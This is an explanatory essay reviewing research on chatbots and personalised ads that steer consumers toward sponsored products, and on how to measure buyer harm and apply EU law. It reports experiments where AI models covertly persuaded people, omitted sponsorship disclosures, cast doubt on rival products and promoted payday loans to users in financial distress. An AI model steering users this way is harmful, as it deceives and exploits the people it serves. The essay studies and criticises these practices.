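OpenAI promises to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers, but a company that makes no such promise could have its shopping assistant recommend whichever product earns the company the most. Researchers have built chatbots that steer people towards sponsored products, to test whether people follow the recommendations and whether they notice the steering.

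### Choosing an e-book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Software marked a random fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. There were five groups:

- Search placement: a conventional search page listed the sponsored books first.
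- Chat placement: a chatbot put the sponsored book first in each set of recommendations but described every book neutrally.
- Persuasion: the researchers also told the chatbot to nudge people towards the sponsored books.
- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot had the same instruction, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books.
- Hidden persuasion: the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

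Each person in the four chat groups talked to one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after debriefing |
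|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Search placement had little or no effect compared with random choice, which would lead people to pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from search to chat raised the share who picked one by about 4 percentage points, which could be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a much larger effect, with about 39 more people in every 100 choosing a sponsored book than with search. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people.

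Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In the persuasion group, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and 80% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the 17.9% in the table. So more than three-quarters of the group didn't suspect the chatbot, but those who did usually knew what it was promoting.

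Hiding the persuasion roughly halved the sponsors' gain over search placement, but people in that group were hardly more likely to notice bias than people who saw no persuasion. A company worried about complaints might consider that trade-off worthwhile.

### How the chatbots persuaded people

Salvi and colleagues used three AI models to classify the chatbots' descriptions of each book, after checking a sample against human judgements. The chatbots almost always praised sponsored books more warmly, and they often tied those books to the reader's stated tastes. They rarely made outright false claims.

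The best predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book were the doubts the chatbot raised about the other books and its brief, flat descriptions of them, rather than praise. A shopper can discount a salesman's enthusiasm, but it is harder to notice that a good alternative was described dully. These findings are correlations, since the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation. Someone already drawn to a sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to say more about it.

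### Strong influence, but on what?

This is strong evidence that a chatbot can change what people choose without their noticing, but much weaker evidence that the chatbot exploited their impulses, because the participants seem to have been about as happy with their books as anyone else.

The $1 offer was a way of checking this. Suppose the 39 people in every 100 whom persuasion diverted had kept their books only half as often as people in the search group. The share of the whole persuasion group keeping their books would then have been:

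(0.61 × 33.1%) + (0.39 × 16.5%) = 26.6%

The actual figure was 37.6%, and the margin of error is small enough to make a fall of that size unlikely, though the experiment can't rule out a smaller loss of interest. People also made this choice within minutes of the conversation, while the chatbot's praise was still fresh in their minds.

The choice people made after debriefing is closer to a considered preference because they then knew about the sponsorship. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, compared with 1 point in the search group. Some of those who switched to cash may have realised they didn't want the book, while others may just have resented being tricked. Even after debriefing, people in the persuasion groups kept their books about as often as people who had used search.

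But the design made a loss unlikely. Software picked the sponsored book at random from several that matched the request, so on average it would be as good as the others. A real advertiser may pay for steering because its product is more expensive or worse and would otherwise lose to competitors. Random selection therefore helps the experiment isolate the chatbot's influence but makes it poorly suited to measuring harm.

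Participants also had little at stake. Nobody had to pay for a book, and about two-thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book, even though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. Someone who barely cares which book they get has little reason to resist a suggestion. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up online, which a doubtful shopper would normally do.

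The experiment therefore does not settle most of the four-part test. It did not measure whether people's immediate wishes differed from their considered ones. The researchers told the models to persuade, so no system had learned to select susceptible people or moments. And a reader who hears unfair doubts about a rival book lacks accurate information, which more time to decide would not by itself provide.

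A follow-up could test whether people chose sponsored books on impulse or because they were poorly informed by adding two groups to the persuasion condition. One would wait until the next day to choose, and the other would choose immediately after reading neutral descriptions of all the books. If waiting led people to choose fewer sponsored books, impulse would be a plausible explanation. If only the neutral descriptions had that effect, the chatbot probably worked by distorting how people compared the books.

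### Whether labels work inside a conversation

With a label and a warning, sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the label may have helped noticeably or not at all. This comparison is also less reliable than the others because the unlabelled group took part in January 2026 and the labelled group in February. Even with the label and warning, people chose sponsored books more than twice as often as people who used search.

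Only 40% of the labelled group reported any bias, which seems odd because the researchers had warned all of them. Some people may have seen the labels and decided that open promotion didn't count as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to what the chatbot was saying. A label on the sponsored book also doesn't alert anyone to the unfairly dull description of the book beside it. The chatbots occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

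In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested ads placed within a chatbot's ordinary answers. The chatbot inferred a profile of each user from the conversation, picked a product to suit the topic and mentioned it in its reply. The 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% noticed no ads. Others noticed the products but didn't necessarily think of them as advertising.

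Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Once they learned about the ads, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive. Very few clicked on the disclosure, but several asked the chatbot about the ads. This suggests a chatbot should be able to answer such questions truthfully. The study measured opinions rather than purchases, so we can't tell whether people who missed the ads would have bought more.

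The position of an ad affects how people react to a label. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations and put the same short ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared the versions in pairs, with and without a label, and gave 18,576 judgements. The researchers turned these into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so 0.25 means no preference.

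People liked the ad best late in the answer when it was unlabelled (0.35, against 0.28 for after the answer), but preferred it after the answer when it was labelled (0.36, against 0.25 for late in the answer). They also said they would be most likely to click a labelled ad if it came after the answer. A company that labels its ads might therefore lose nothing by keeping them out of the answer. However, the researchers asked which ad people would click if they had to click one, and people may behave differently when they can ignore both.

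### Recommending the dearer flight

The e-book chatbots were instructed to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, examined what models do when their operator only encourages them to favour a sponsor. They had 23 models act as booking assistants for a travel site whose instructions suggested, but did not require, giving priority to sponsoring airlines. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other.

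Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. The e-book experiment found no such differences between models, perhaps because its instruction left them less discretion.

In another test, the customer had already asked to book an unsponsored flight. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative anyway. When the models did this, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves.

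The models generally recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed disadvantaged (49%). This is consistent with recommending it to those who could afford it. But with step-by-step reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick mentioned the sponsored alternative to 53% of disadvantaged customers and 31% of privileged ones. When a customer couldn't afford either flight, the models still recommended the more expensive one 31.5% of the time on average.

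The most troubling result concerns payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due within weeks. The user described serious money trouble and asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote certain lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the loans, while every other model tested did so at least 60% of the time.

This case is also the closest to exploiting an impulse. A payday loan gives the borrower cash now and costs a lot later, so present bias makes it look better than it is. But no borrower took part in the experiment, and some real borrowers may have compared their options carefully and found nothing better. The flight tests had no human customers either, and a traveller who saw both prices might well ignore the recommendation and save $700.

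### A short request that stops the steering

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these tests on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The central result held up, with the models recommending the sponsored flight about half the time. The researchers then added one of four short requests to the customer's message:

| Customer's request | Sponsored flight, ten open models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
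|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

When the researchers changed the site's own instructions to tell GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests, its rate fell from 45% to 26%, while the request for a table cut it to zero.

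The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests. That request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and a similar instruction worked nearly as well without a table. In effect, the customer had already made the decision and left the model to look up the answer. Someone choosing a novel can't state such a simple rule. A neutral table might still help them by describing every book fairly, but Maier and colleagues tested only flights.

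The customer also has to think of asking. Fewer than a quarter of people in the unlabelled e-book persuasion group noticed anything wrong, so most would have had no reason to ask. Asking would have to become a habit, like comparing prices on two websites before booking.

Maier and colleagues confirmed the payday loan result too. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The software counted any mention of a payday loan or certain lenders as promotion, even a warning against them. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that this miscounted fewer than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that. Even if none of the 30 was miscounted, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%, though most replies would still have promoted the loans.

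The researchers argue that asking for a comparison wouldn't protect people in financial distress, because they are in no position to shop around. This is plausible but untested, since the researchers never added the requests to the loan conversations. A table that included cheaper ways of borrowing might help some of them, and this would be easy to test.

The repeat also shows how much these percentages depend on which model does the grading. Three AI models graded the same flight recommendations and put the sponsored share at 47%, 65% and 71%. Their figures for replies that failed to mention sponsorship ranged from 5% to 34%. Ai and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked eight models to judge ad placement. Even the most consistent model reversed about a quarter of its decisions when the order of the two versions was swapped. The exact rates in the flight experiments are therefore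 uncertain, but the effect of the customers' requests is much more certain because it was large whichever model did the grading.

### Steering through questions

An auditor who checks only the final recommendation could miss some steering. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a simulated shop to examine an assistant that favours a sponsor through the questions it asks. Suppose a sponsored running shoe has excellent cushioning but wears out quickly. The assistant asks the runner how much cushioning they want but never asks how long the shoes need to last. A second program, which has no information about the sponsorship, then recommends the shoe that best fits the answers.

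Both the runner and the second program have been honest, yet the runner may get the wrong shoe. Like the unfairly dull book descriptions, this kind of steering works by leaving something out, so there is no false claim to find. The simulation had no human shoppers, so it can't show how often such questions would change a purchase. An auditor could test for the problem by giving the assistant the same customer twice, changing only which shoe has a sponsor, and seeing whether the questions change.

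### Beyond a single conversation

The e-book experiment is a poor guide to how people respond to a chatbot they already know well. It tested a single session with an unfamiliar shopping assistant, and the typical participant finished in about 11 minutes. Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated conversations could make people either more trusting or more sceptical. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for months might take its suggestion as they would a friend's, or might have learned which of its suggestions to ignore.

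*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) uses browsing records to follow people for seven days after an AI assistant named a brand. Even people who had shown no previous interest in the brand went on to search for it, visit its website or go to a retailer. This suggests that recommendations matter outside the laboratory, but the study did not randomly assign them, so something else, such as a sudden need for new shoes, could have prompted both the recommendation and the search. The records also show visits rather than spending, and they don't show whether people were glad they had visited.

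To learn whether steering harms people over time, researchers would need to follow them for weeks while they spent their own money, with the paid recommendations switched on for a random half of them. They could then compare what the two groups paid, what they returned and which purchases they still wanted a month later.

### From steering to ads below an answer

ChatGPT's ads are presented differently. An independent audit by Emma Lurie and colleagues, cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), found that they appeared below ChatGPT's response and separate from its text. The 61.2% in the e-book experiment is therefore not an estimate of their effect.

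The chat placement group is a better comparison, because its chatbot also described the sponsored products neutrally. In that group, 26.8% chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly more than with search. The match is still imperfect, because the sponsored books had no labels and appeared among the chatbot's own recommendations, so people could reasonably take them for advice. A labelled ad in its own space might have less effect, or more if an auction matched it closely to the conversation.

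A direct test would randomly assign users to three groups. The first would see an ad in a labelled box below the chatbot's answer, the second would see the same ad within the answer, and the third would see no ad. Comparing purchases in the first and third groups would measure the effect of the separate ad, and comparing the first two would measure how much separating the ad from the answer protects users.

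OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after clicking an ad, are closer to the labelled persuasion group, in which 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book. People who know they are talking to a shop may be more careful, but they have just clicked on its ad, so they may be easier to persuade than the average reader.

Paid content can also get into a chatbot's answer without the developer having sold it. AI agents use outside tools, such as a shop's product search, and some of these tools include ads in the results they return. Pouryousef and colleagues looked for such ads in November 2026 and found evidence of them on 0.57% of 101,363 publicly accessible tool servers. Of the ads they collected, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. Even then, the label goes to the model, which can leave it out of the answer the person reads. The researchers did not test how often this happens.

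## Measuring whether buyers end up worse off

A shopper tempted or steered by an ad may still get a good product at a fair price. The loss condition of the four-part test therefore requires separate evidence that buyers are worse off, judged by their own considered aims, than they would have been without the ad.

Suppose an ad persuades someone to spend $60 on a gadget. If they would otherwise have bought an equally good one for $45, they have lost $15. If they would otherwise have bought nothing, they have lost $40 if the gadget is worth $20 to them, or gained $10 if it is worth $70. Researchers can't directly observe what the gadget is worth to the buyer or what the buyer would have done without the ad, so they have to use other measures.

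| Measure | What it detects | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Purchases that buyers undo | It misses regretted purchases that people keep, and it includes shoes that didn't fit |
| Complaints | Fraud and serious disputes | Many embarrassed or resigned buyers never complain |
| Stated regret | Disappointment, even with things people keep | It includes faulty products, and people like to justify what they have paid for |
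| Keeping a purchase instead of taking cash | Whether the product is worth more to the buyer than a given sum | The answer depends on the sum, and people often overvalue what they already own |
| Debt | Losses large enough to strain a budget | Illness and unemployment also cause debt, and one $60 mistake barely shows |
| Choices made after a delay | Purchases that depend on the moment | People forget, and a delay can also stop purchases they would have enjoyed |

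A measure can even move in the wrong direction. If a shop starts charging $8 for returns, the return rate will fall, but unhappy buyers will be worse off.

Combining a delay with a later question about regret is better than using either alone. Suppose a delay prevents 200 purchases. If the number of regretted purchases falls by 150, most of the purchases it prevented would have been mistakes. If the number falls by only 20, the delay mostly stopped purchases people would not have regretted.

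Marketing researchers have seldom looked for losses to buyers. A review of 290 articles on AI marketing from leading journals found that only 33 addressed its possible harms, according to Ocean State Media's *AI has Benefited Marketing, but the Negative Effects Remain Under-Researched*.

### Prices and sellers

One way to estimate a loss is to compare the advertised product with what the person could have found by searching. *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2024) did this in two experiments a year apart, with 487 and 490 participants. Participants supplied links from display ads they had seen while browsing. Research assistants recorded each product's price and seller, then looked for similar products in Google's unpaid search results. Each participant rated up to nine products, including advertised ones, competitors from search and random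 ones.

In both experiments, the targeted ads were associated with higher prices and lower-quality sellers than the search results were. In the second, which covered 2,370 products, prices were 25% higher on average in the ads than in the search results, and F-rated sellers were significantly more common, according to Jiang's *Discussion: "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"*. The estimated benefit to participants was highest for products from search, lower for advertised products and lowest for random ones.

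This is good evidence that people who buy through display ads could often do better. It is weaker evidence that the ads cause a loss, because the research assistants did the searching. A busy person might happily pay extra to avoid that work, or might never have searched. The participants also rated products rather than buying them. The experiments covered display ads in the Chrome browser, so the results may not apply to Instagram or phones.

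As with the glossy products in the earlier model, buyers may also overpay because they lack information, not because they act on impulse.

### Regret with and without ads

Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking*, measured regret directly in a four-week experiment. They asked a random half of the participants without ad-blockers to install one, and a random half of those with ad-blockers to remove theirs. All participants had said they would switch for about $20 or less. At the start and end, they rated how strongly they agreed that they had recently bought things they wished they hadn't.

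Installing an ad-blocker reduced regret by 0.35 standard deviations. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.69, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. Among people who removed their ad-blockers, regret rose by 0.24 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and satisfaction with purchases fell by 0.37 standard deviations, which was borderline significant.

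Neither change significantly affected how much people said they spent. The ads may have led people to buy worse things rather than more things, which would fit the evidence on prices and sellers. But participants reported their weekly spending in broad bands, such as $100 to $250, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change.

The bigger weakness is that people dropped out unevenly. Of the 108 people asked to install an ad-blocker, 31 didn't finish, compared with 9 of the 113 asked to carry on as before. Several of the 31 left because they refused to install one. If people who enjoy ads were the most likely to leave, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. Participants also knew whether they were blocking ads, which may have influenced how they remembered their purchases. An ad-blocker removes both personalised and unpersonalised ads. The draft is also preliminary.

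An earlier laboratory experiment found no such benefit from blocking ads. Frik, Haviland and Acquisti, in *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Product Search and Purchase Behavior*, had 212 people shop with real money at stake. Blocking ads had no significant effect on the prices they paid, the time they spent searching or their satisfaction. This may be because the ads were contextual and only behavioural targeting causes regret, or because a short shopping task in a laboratory gives people little chance to be tempted.

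### Facebook users who see no ads

The largest experiment on how ads affect users comes from Facebook, which since 2013 has randomly assigned 0.5% of its users to see no ads in their newsfeed. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries, some from that group and some who saw ads as usual. They offered each person a randomly chosen sum, from $5 to $100, to give up Facebook for a month. The offers were real for a small random sample of those who accepted.

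The median user wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them. This 91-cent difference could easily be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from a $3.06 reduction in Facebook's monthly value with ads to a $1.25 increase. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook.

This is strong evidence that ads do not make Facebook much less valuable to the typical user. It is little help in judging what happens when people buy the products, because someone who regrets a $60 gadget is unlikely to subtract $60 from what Facebook is worth to them. In slides on *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis says a full analysis should also consider people who click on an ad and buy a product.

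The median can also hide losses to a minority. If ads cost 5% of users $100 a month each and everyone else nothing, the average loss would be $5 a month, but the median valuation would barely change.

Even an average can understate harm when people differ. Daniel Wood, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, illustrated this at a February 2026 workshop with the example of a free service that secretly sells its users' data (his slides are published in the FTC's *Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data Driven Economy*). In his example, the service's value to its users is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and each user would need $10 to accept the sale of their data. The 10% who value the service at less than $10 would have refused it had they known, and they lose $5 each on average, which is 50 cents per user when spread across all users.

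Suppose instead that half the users would need $20 and the other half don't mind. The average is still $10, but a fifth of the first half, or 10% of all users, lose $10 each on average, so the total loss doubles to $1 per user. Similarly, if an ad conceals a credit card's late fees, and those fees cost some buyers a lot and others nothing, a calculation based on the average fee could understate the loss.

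Four of the Facebook study's seven authors worked at Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. Random assignment makes it harder for a conflict of interest to distort the result, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment without Meta's help. The study also compared seeing ads with seeing none, so it can't show whether personalisation makes ads better or worse for users.

### Fraud after Apple limited tracking

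In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By March 2022 only 17% of users had agreed. Android made no such change, so *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) could compare areas of the United States with different shares of iPhone users.

After Apple's policy change, complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were 6.1% lower in places where the iPhone share was 10 percentage points higher. In the August 2025 revision of the paper, the researchers estimate that the policy reduced fraud losses by about $274 million a year, roughly 2% of the $12.5 billion that Americans reported losing to fraud in 2024.

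Areas with many iPhones differ from other areas in many ways, but complaints had followed similar trends in both before Apple's change. Complaints also fell mainly for problems that depend on stolen data, such as identity theft, while those about mortgages and student loans changed little. The price of financial data and data from phones rose on hidden online markets, as one would expect if less was available. Bian and colleagues also found that after the United States repealed planned privacy rules for internet providers in 2017, financial fraud rose in areas whose providers had poor data practices.

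Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that limiting tracking reduces fraud. They don't show that personalised ads exploit anyone's impulses, because a criminal can open an account in someone's name without showing them an ad. A regulator should count this fraud among the harms of collecting data for advertising, but it doesn't meet the mechanism condition of the four-part test.

### How personalisation may help buyers

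Supporters of personalised ads argue that they help people find products they want, save them time searching and let small firms reach customers. Implement Consulting Group's *Personal Touch* (2025), a report that Google commissioned, estimates the boost to the European Union's competitiveness at €100 billion. Google earns money from such ads, so the claim needs independent support.

The evidence that personalised ads find people better products is mixed. In the first experiment by Schnadower Mustri and colleagues, participants found the targeted products more relevant than random ones. In the second, this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether people had already searched for the product. An ad for shoes someone looked at yesterday may be a useful reminder, but it hasn't saved them the work of finding the shoes.

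There is better evidence that ads introduce people to new brands. ARF, an advertising research organisation, describes a study by Vilma Todri that used browsing and purchase records from 2015 to 2018, with data on more than 90,000 American buyers. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues cite Todri's finding that ad-blockers can shift spending from unfamiliar brands towards familiar ones. The people in this study chose whether to block ads, and the records don't show whether those who tried a new brand were pleased with it.

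Ads may also inform people indirectly. *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search* describes an experiment in a simulated online shop, where display ads changed what people believed about a product's price and quality even when the wording mentioned neither. These beliefs affected what people searched for and bought. This can help or harm buyers, depending on whether the ads make their beliefs more or less accurate.

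The argument about small firms is the strongest. Large sellers dominate search results, so a small one may need targeted ads to be seen at all. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) discusses research on online shops after Apple limited tracking. Revenue fell by 39.4% among the companies most dependent on Meta, although the researchers describe such losses as missed growth rather than an absolute decline. Firms that could move their advertising elsewhere didn't lose revenue.

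Moradi and colleagues point out that consumers might even have gained if the firms that suffered were selling poor products at high prices. Nobody has shown that they were, and good small firms may have suffered too.

Buyers could also lose if small firms disappear. According to Pavlus's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?*, Nils Wernerfelt, a co-author of the Facebook study, argues that firms close and prices rise when digital ads become less effective. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wernerfelt and others that found higher prices and more concentrated markets in the United States after such a drop in effectiveness.

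This is consistent with the finding that products in targeted ads cost more. A person who clicks on an ad may pay more than they would have after searching, while competition from small advertisers keeps prices lower for everyone, including people who never click.

Personalised ads also help to pay for free websites, but it is unclear how much they contribute. Moradi and colleagues cite one study in which tracking raised publishers' revenue by as little as 4%. They also cite a test by Google in which revenue fell by 52% when the company disabled cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. That test didn't include what publishers could have earned by selling the space elsewhere.

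Moradi and colleagues call the evidence on consumers "mixed and highly contextual". Personalisation probably helps some small sellers and their customers, but those benefits don't undo any losses to other buyers.

### Trials in progress

Two trials from 2026 should help to separate the effect of personalisation from that of advertising in general. In *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo (2026) plan to follow 1,200 Americans for three months each. A third will see no display ads, a third only contextual ads, and a third personalised ads as usual. The researchers will record browsing, purchases, returns and satisfaction. They will also distinguish shopping that began with a click on an ad from shopping people started themselves, which should help to show whether ads create desires or help people fulfil existing ones.

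With 400 people per group, the trial can reliably detect a change of about 5 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 7%. It would probably miss a smaller change, even one that would affect millions of people across a whole platform.

In *Experience and the Demand for Ad Personalization*, Farronato and colleagues (2026) set out to switch personalisation on or off for about 1,500 people on Google, Meta and Amazon. They made purchases a secondary outcome because the trial might be too small to detect a difference.

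### An experiment inside the ranking system

Neither trial changes what the ranking system learns to maximise. A platform could test whether this objective causes losses by randomly assigning users to three groups:

1. Sales: the platform ranks ads with a model trained on all sales.
2. Kept sales: it uses the same kind of model, trained only on sales that buyers don't return.
3. Delay: it ranks ads as in the first group, but anyone who buys through an ad must confirm the purchase the next day, after a reminder.

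The platform would then record all purchases and returns for three months, and ask buyers a month after each purchase whether they regretted it. If the second group made fewer regretted purchases than the first, training on all sales would be part of the cause of the regret. If only the third group made fewer, the regretted purchases would seem to depend on the moment, and returns would be a poor signal for training the system.

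The experiment has to be large. A common rule of thumb gives the number of buyers needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two regret rates and d is the difference between them. The 16 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell a regret rate of 10% from one of 12%:

n ≈ 16 × 0.11 × 0.89 / 0.02² ≈ 3,900

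If one person in a hundred buys, each group needs about 390,000 people, or nearly 1.2 million across all groups. Distinguishing 10% from 11% would take about 15,000 buyers per group, which means 1.5 million people in each.

### Why the comparison must include everyone

It would be a mistake to compare only the buyers in each group. The platform assigns users at random, but they aren't assigned at random to buy, and the ranking or the delay can change who does. Suppose 100,000 people are in the first group and 100,000 in the third. The delay makes 200 people give up on purchases they would have enjoyed, and changes nothing else:

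| | Sales group | Delay group |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 1,000 | 800 |
| Buyers with regrets | 100 | 100 |
| Regret rate among buyers | 10% | 12.5% |
| Regretted purchases per 100,000 people | 100 | 100 |

The delay doesn't change how many people regret a purchase, but it prevents 200 satisfactory purchases. Regret seems to increase when only buyers are counted, because there are fewer of them. The researchers should therefore report both regretted and satisfactory purchases for everyone they assigned.

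This comparison needs slightly more people. If one person in a hundred buys, regret rates of 10% and 12% among buyers mean 100 and 120 regretted purchases per 100,000 people, and the same rule gives about 440,000 people per group.

Unanswered surveys make the required sample much larger still. In the Facebook study, only about 4% of people who saw the invitation answered the main question. If 4% of buyers answered the question about regret, each group would need about 11 million people. Paying buyers to answer would help, but the researchers would also have to check that the groups were equally likely to respond. In the Facebook study, people who saw no ads responded more often than people who saw ads.

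The groups could also affect each other through advertisers' budgets. If the first group's ranking uses up a shoe shop's budget by noon, the second group will see fewer of the shop's ads that afternoon, regardless of how the model was trained. The platform can prevent this by giving each group a separate share of every advertiser's budget.

Outside researchers can't run this experiment, because they can't retrain the ranking model, divide the budgets or see records of people who bought nothing. A platform can do all of this, but would need shops to report returns. A regulator could oversee the experiment if it had the legal power to require one and inspect the records.

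Meta could start with a much simpler study, asking users whether they had bought anything in the past month that they wished they hadn't. It could compare a sample of people who see newsfeed ads with a sample from its group who don't. Meta has more than three billion users, so that group should contain about 15 million people. The comparison would measure the effect of all newsfeed ads, not of the ranking objective, but it would show whether the fall in regret in the small ad-blocker experiment also appears on Facebook.

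## Judging an ad system against current law

No general statute in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States bans exploiting impulses as such. Existing laws ban related practices, such as deceiving people, profiling children or exploiting a disability, and each law requires different evidence. Proof that people regret what they bought through an ad would not by itself show that anyone broke the law.

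Suppose a phone game imitates a slot machine. Players buy virtual coins with money and can never win money back. The game's maker pays a platform to find people who will buy coins, and the platform's model learns that the most likely buyers are people who have deleted the game and later reinstalled it. The platform shows them the ad again within hours of their next deletion. The ad is honest and labelled, and nobody at either company has noticed the pattern. If experiments confirmed that the ad works on people who are trying to stop, and that they lose money because of it, the case would meet all the conditions of the four-part test.

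### Two bans in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists prohibited uses. Two of them concern influence over people's decisions:

| Element | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Use of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
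| Distortion | The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to decide in an informed way, so they do something they otherwise wouldn't have done | The system materially distorts the person's behaviour |
| Aim | Distortion is the objective or the effect | The same |
| Harm | Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely | The same |

An investigator has to prove every element in a column but doesn't have to prove intent, because an effect is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the manipulation ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully" in the ban. A company therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its model found the technique unaided.

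The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them date only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most member states consulted for the report saw no need to change the list of bans, partly because they had so little experience of using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025), the Commission argues that courts and regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so large, though the guidelines don't bind courts.

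The European Commission's guidelines are fairly reassuring for advertisers. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that using AI to personalise ads is "not inherently manipulative", provided the system doesn't use manipulative techniques or exploit vulnerabilities. The Commission also exempts "lawful persuasion", which Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) summarises as influence that is transparent, facilitates free and informed consent, and complies with other laws.

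These criteria mostly concern whether people are informed and have given permission. The midnight shoe buyer may know the price, recognise the ad and have agreed to personalisation, but still buy something they would have decided against on reflection. The exemption is therefore much better at screening out deceptive ads than ads that lead people to buy on impulse.

The Commission also expects chatbot developers to build in safeguards against manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm before they release a product. A shopping assistant instructed to persuade people without their noticing, like the one in the e-book experiment, probably uses a manipulative technique. But choosing a slightly worse free book is not significant harm, so the ban would probably not cover that experiment.

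### Applying the bans to the slot-machine game

Under the manipulation ban, an investigator would first have to identify a manipulative technique, which is difficult because the ad itself is honest. The choice of who sees it and when is what looks objectionable. The investigator could argue that reaching people just after they try to quit is itself a manipulative technique. The platform would reply that it only predicted who would be interested, as every advertising system does.

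The vulnerability ban fits the facts better, but it covers only three sources of vulnerability, and a tendency to give in to temptation isn't one of them. A diagnosed gambling disorder might count as a disability, since the Act's preamble uses a definition that includes long-term mental impairments. According to EPR, the guidelines refer to "cognitive and other limitations and weaknesses in persons with disabilities". But many people who delete a game three times have no diagnosis, and this game doesn't pay out money, so a court might not treat playing it as gambling. Serious debt could count as an economic situation. In either case, the investigator would have to show that the system exploits the disability or the debt, rather than a spending history that people with neither can also have.

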